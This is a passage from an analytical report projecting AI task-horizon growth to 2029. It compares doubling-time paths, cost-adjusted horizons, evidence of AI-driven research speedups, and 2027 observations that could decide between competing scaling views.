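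The next table shows the longest tasks a model could do in December 2029 for no more than a person would charge, if every new record starts at ten times the human price.

| Path | Record horizon | Affordable horizon, costs falling 10x a year | Affordable horizon, costs falling 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 33,000 hours | 4,100 hours | 1,700 hours |
| Seven months | 1,250 hours | 380 hours | 230 hours |
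| Twelve months | 200 hours | 100 hours | 75 hours |
| Mixed | 690 hours | 380 hours | 290 hours |

The same delay takes more hours off the task horizon when horizons grow quickly than when they grow slowly. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 17-month delay is more than four doublings, so the affordable horizon is about a twentieth of the record. If it doubles every 12 months, the affordable horizon is more than a third of the record.

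OpenAI's latest release suggests that prices can fall faster than this. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra came out only about two and a half months earlier. OpenAI cut the price per token by just 20%, so most of the saving must have come from the model using fewer tokens or cheaper kinds of token. But the figures are OpenAI's own, and one pair of models isn't enough to establish a yearly rate. The benchmark also gives partial credit, which is easier to earn than finishing a long software project.

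### Reliability and messier work

The paths above are for 50% success. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, as METR expects because the two horizons have followed similar trends, the 80% horizon in December 2029 would be about four work-years on the fast path, 310 hours on the seven-month path and 51 hours on the 12-month path. The 80% horizon would reach any given length two doublings after the 50% horizon, which is eight months later on the fast path and two years later on the 12-month path.

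Estimates from real work are much lower. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about 430 hours, or two and a half work-months, in December 2029. This is between the seven-month and 12-month paths, because growth is fairly rapid but starts from a much lower point.

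The same data imply an 80% horizon that barely grew between March and October, though that estimate is shaky. At that pace, the horizon would still be under an hour at the end of 2029. Slow growth is a bigger problem than a low starting point because, as Naam points out, exponential growth soon closes even a 100-fold gap, which takes only seven doublings.

The paths also cover only the tasks in METR's suite, which are mostly software work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons for visual computer use stayed 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, they would be 12 to 31 hours in December 2029 on the seven-month path, while the software horizon would be more than seven work-months.

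### Tasks too long to time

A horizon of 33,000 hours, about 16 years of work for one person, may not describe any real task. METR counts something as one long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. People nearly always divide 16 years of work among a team. Even the 1,250-hour tasks of the seven-month path would be hard to measure. At $120 an hour, timing one person on one such task would cost $150,000, and that person might not finish.

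ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

Some agents already complete projects far longer than their measured horizons, although the results are imperfect. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game, which would take a person weeks or months. METR's set also includes 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. The horizon METR measures in 2029 will therefore depend heavily on which long tasks it chooses. A suite of well-specified projects with good tests would give a much longer horizon than a suite of tasks with vague instructions.

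Nguyen and Fithian found that, outside a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, task difficulty for AI rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Within the range METR has measured, each doubling beyond half an hour is about as hard as the one before. This gives no support for bending the projected paths upwards, as some people who expect fast growth would do because they believe long doublings get easier. However, the suite contains few tasks long enough to reveal a change.

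### A speedup from AI research

None of the four paths assumes that AI systems will speed up AI research more than they do now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence for including a further speedup. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, measured on the company's own index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

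If a speedup of that size carried over to horizons, it would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months and cancel the slowdown that the catch-up view predicts. Applying it to the four-month path until 2029 gives a horizon of more than 15,000 work-years, which is mostly a reason not to extend the assumption that far. METR's outlook covers only the next 12 months. METR saw no evidence of major limits from algorithms, compute or data in that period, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in that conclusion.

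Adding only one year of faster growth is more defensible. On the seven-month path, one year at 1.9 times the normal pace adds about one and a half doublings and raises the December 2029 horizon from 1,250 hours to about 3,600, or 1.8 work-years. Even this estimate may be too high. METR cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate may also be too low if AI systems automate more of the research and the speedup grows.

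### Forecasts that take a side on scaling

Few published forecasts attach a date to a claim about RL or inference. Greenblatt's comes closest. He forecast that task horizons would double about every 170 days. Extended from 16 hours to December 2029, that rate gives a horizon of about 3,800 hours, or 1.9 work-years. This is well above what doubling every seven months would give, even though Greenblatt treated o3 as a one-time jump.

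Neither Ord nor Epoch AI, in its reply to him, gives a horizon for 2029. Epoch AI observes that models' ability to reason in a single pass, without a chain of thought, seems to be improving exponentially, and that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. If the cause is larger models, horizons could keep growing after RL stops being cheap to scale, but each token would probably cost more.

People who expect AI research to speed itself up forecast much faster growth. According to Naam, the fast scenario in *AI 2027* had models doing tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027, though it has since been updated. A constant four-month doubling from 16 hours gives only about 510 hours by then, a quarter of a work-year. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Models would then have a horizon of about five work-months on the four-month path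 and just under one work-month on the seven-month path.

Recent forecasts of the research speedup have been too low. Zvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. These misses are a reason to take the fast path more seriously than most forecasters did a year earlier, but they are weaker evidence about 2028 and 2029, when compute growth is likely to slow.

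### Observations that could decide between them by the end of 2027

Growth during 2027, measured on one set of tasks or one index, will separate the three constant paths better than the record horizon at the end of that year. Starting from 16 hours, the paths reach 510, 116 and 51 hours, but METR's starting interval is so wide that the ranges around these figures overlap. The last column uses Naam's rule of thumb of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) per doubling of the 80% horizon.

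| Doubling time during 2027 | Growth of horizon over the year | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 8x | 15 points |
| Seven months | 3.3x | 9 points |
| Twelve months | 2x | 5 points |

**The catch-up view** would lose the most support if a leading developer disclosed that its RL compute had matched its pretraining compute by early 2027, and its models then kept improving at the four-month pace without faster growth in total compute. Without that disclosure, anyone who holds the view could reply that the low-cost increases in RL compute had not run out. A rise of 15 ECI points in 2027 would still count against the prediction that growth slows by then, but it would not show why the prediction failed.

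**Ord's view** implies that longer horizons will cost users more relative to human work. The strongest evidence against it would be a model that, at launch, completes 100-hour software tasks for well under $12,000 per success, the price of an engineer at $120 an hour, after a training run that mainly scaled up RL. o3 cost about three times the human price at a horizon of an hour and a half. If that ratio fell while horizons grew more than 50-fold, RL would have made models better at long tasks without making users pay most of the cost. METR could test this by publishing the horizon at each level of spending, as it did for GPT-5, at real prices.

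**The view that fast growth can continue** would look weakest if ECI rose by nine points or fewer in 2027 while developers' compute kept growing threefold or more and their researchers relied even more on agents. Better algorithms and AI research labour would then have failed to make up for slower RL scaling under conditions where they should have. OpenAI's research tasks offer a separate check. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon on these tasks would reach three hours by December 2027 if it doubled every four months, and about 24 minutes at the recent pace.

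A deliberate slowdown could make this last test unreliable. Amodei has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If companies choose to train less, ECI could rise slowly even if their methods were improving as fast as ever. The gain per unit of training compute would then be the better measure, but outsiders could calculate it only if the companies published how much compute they used.
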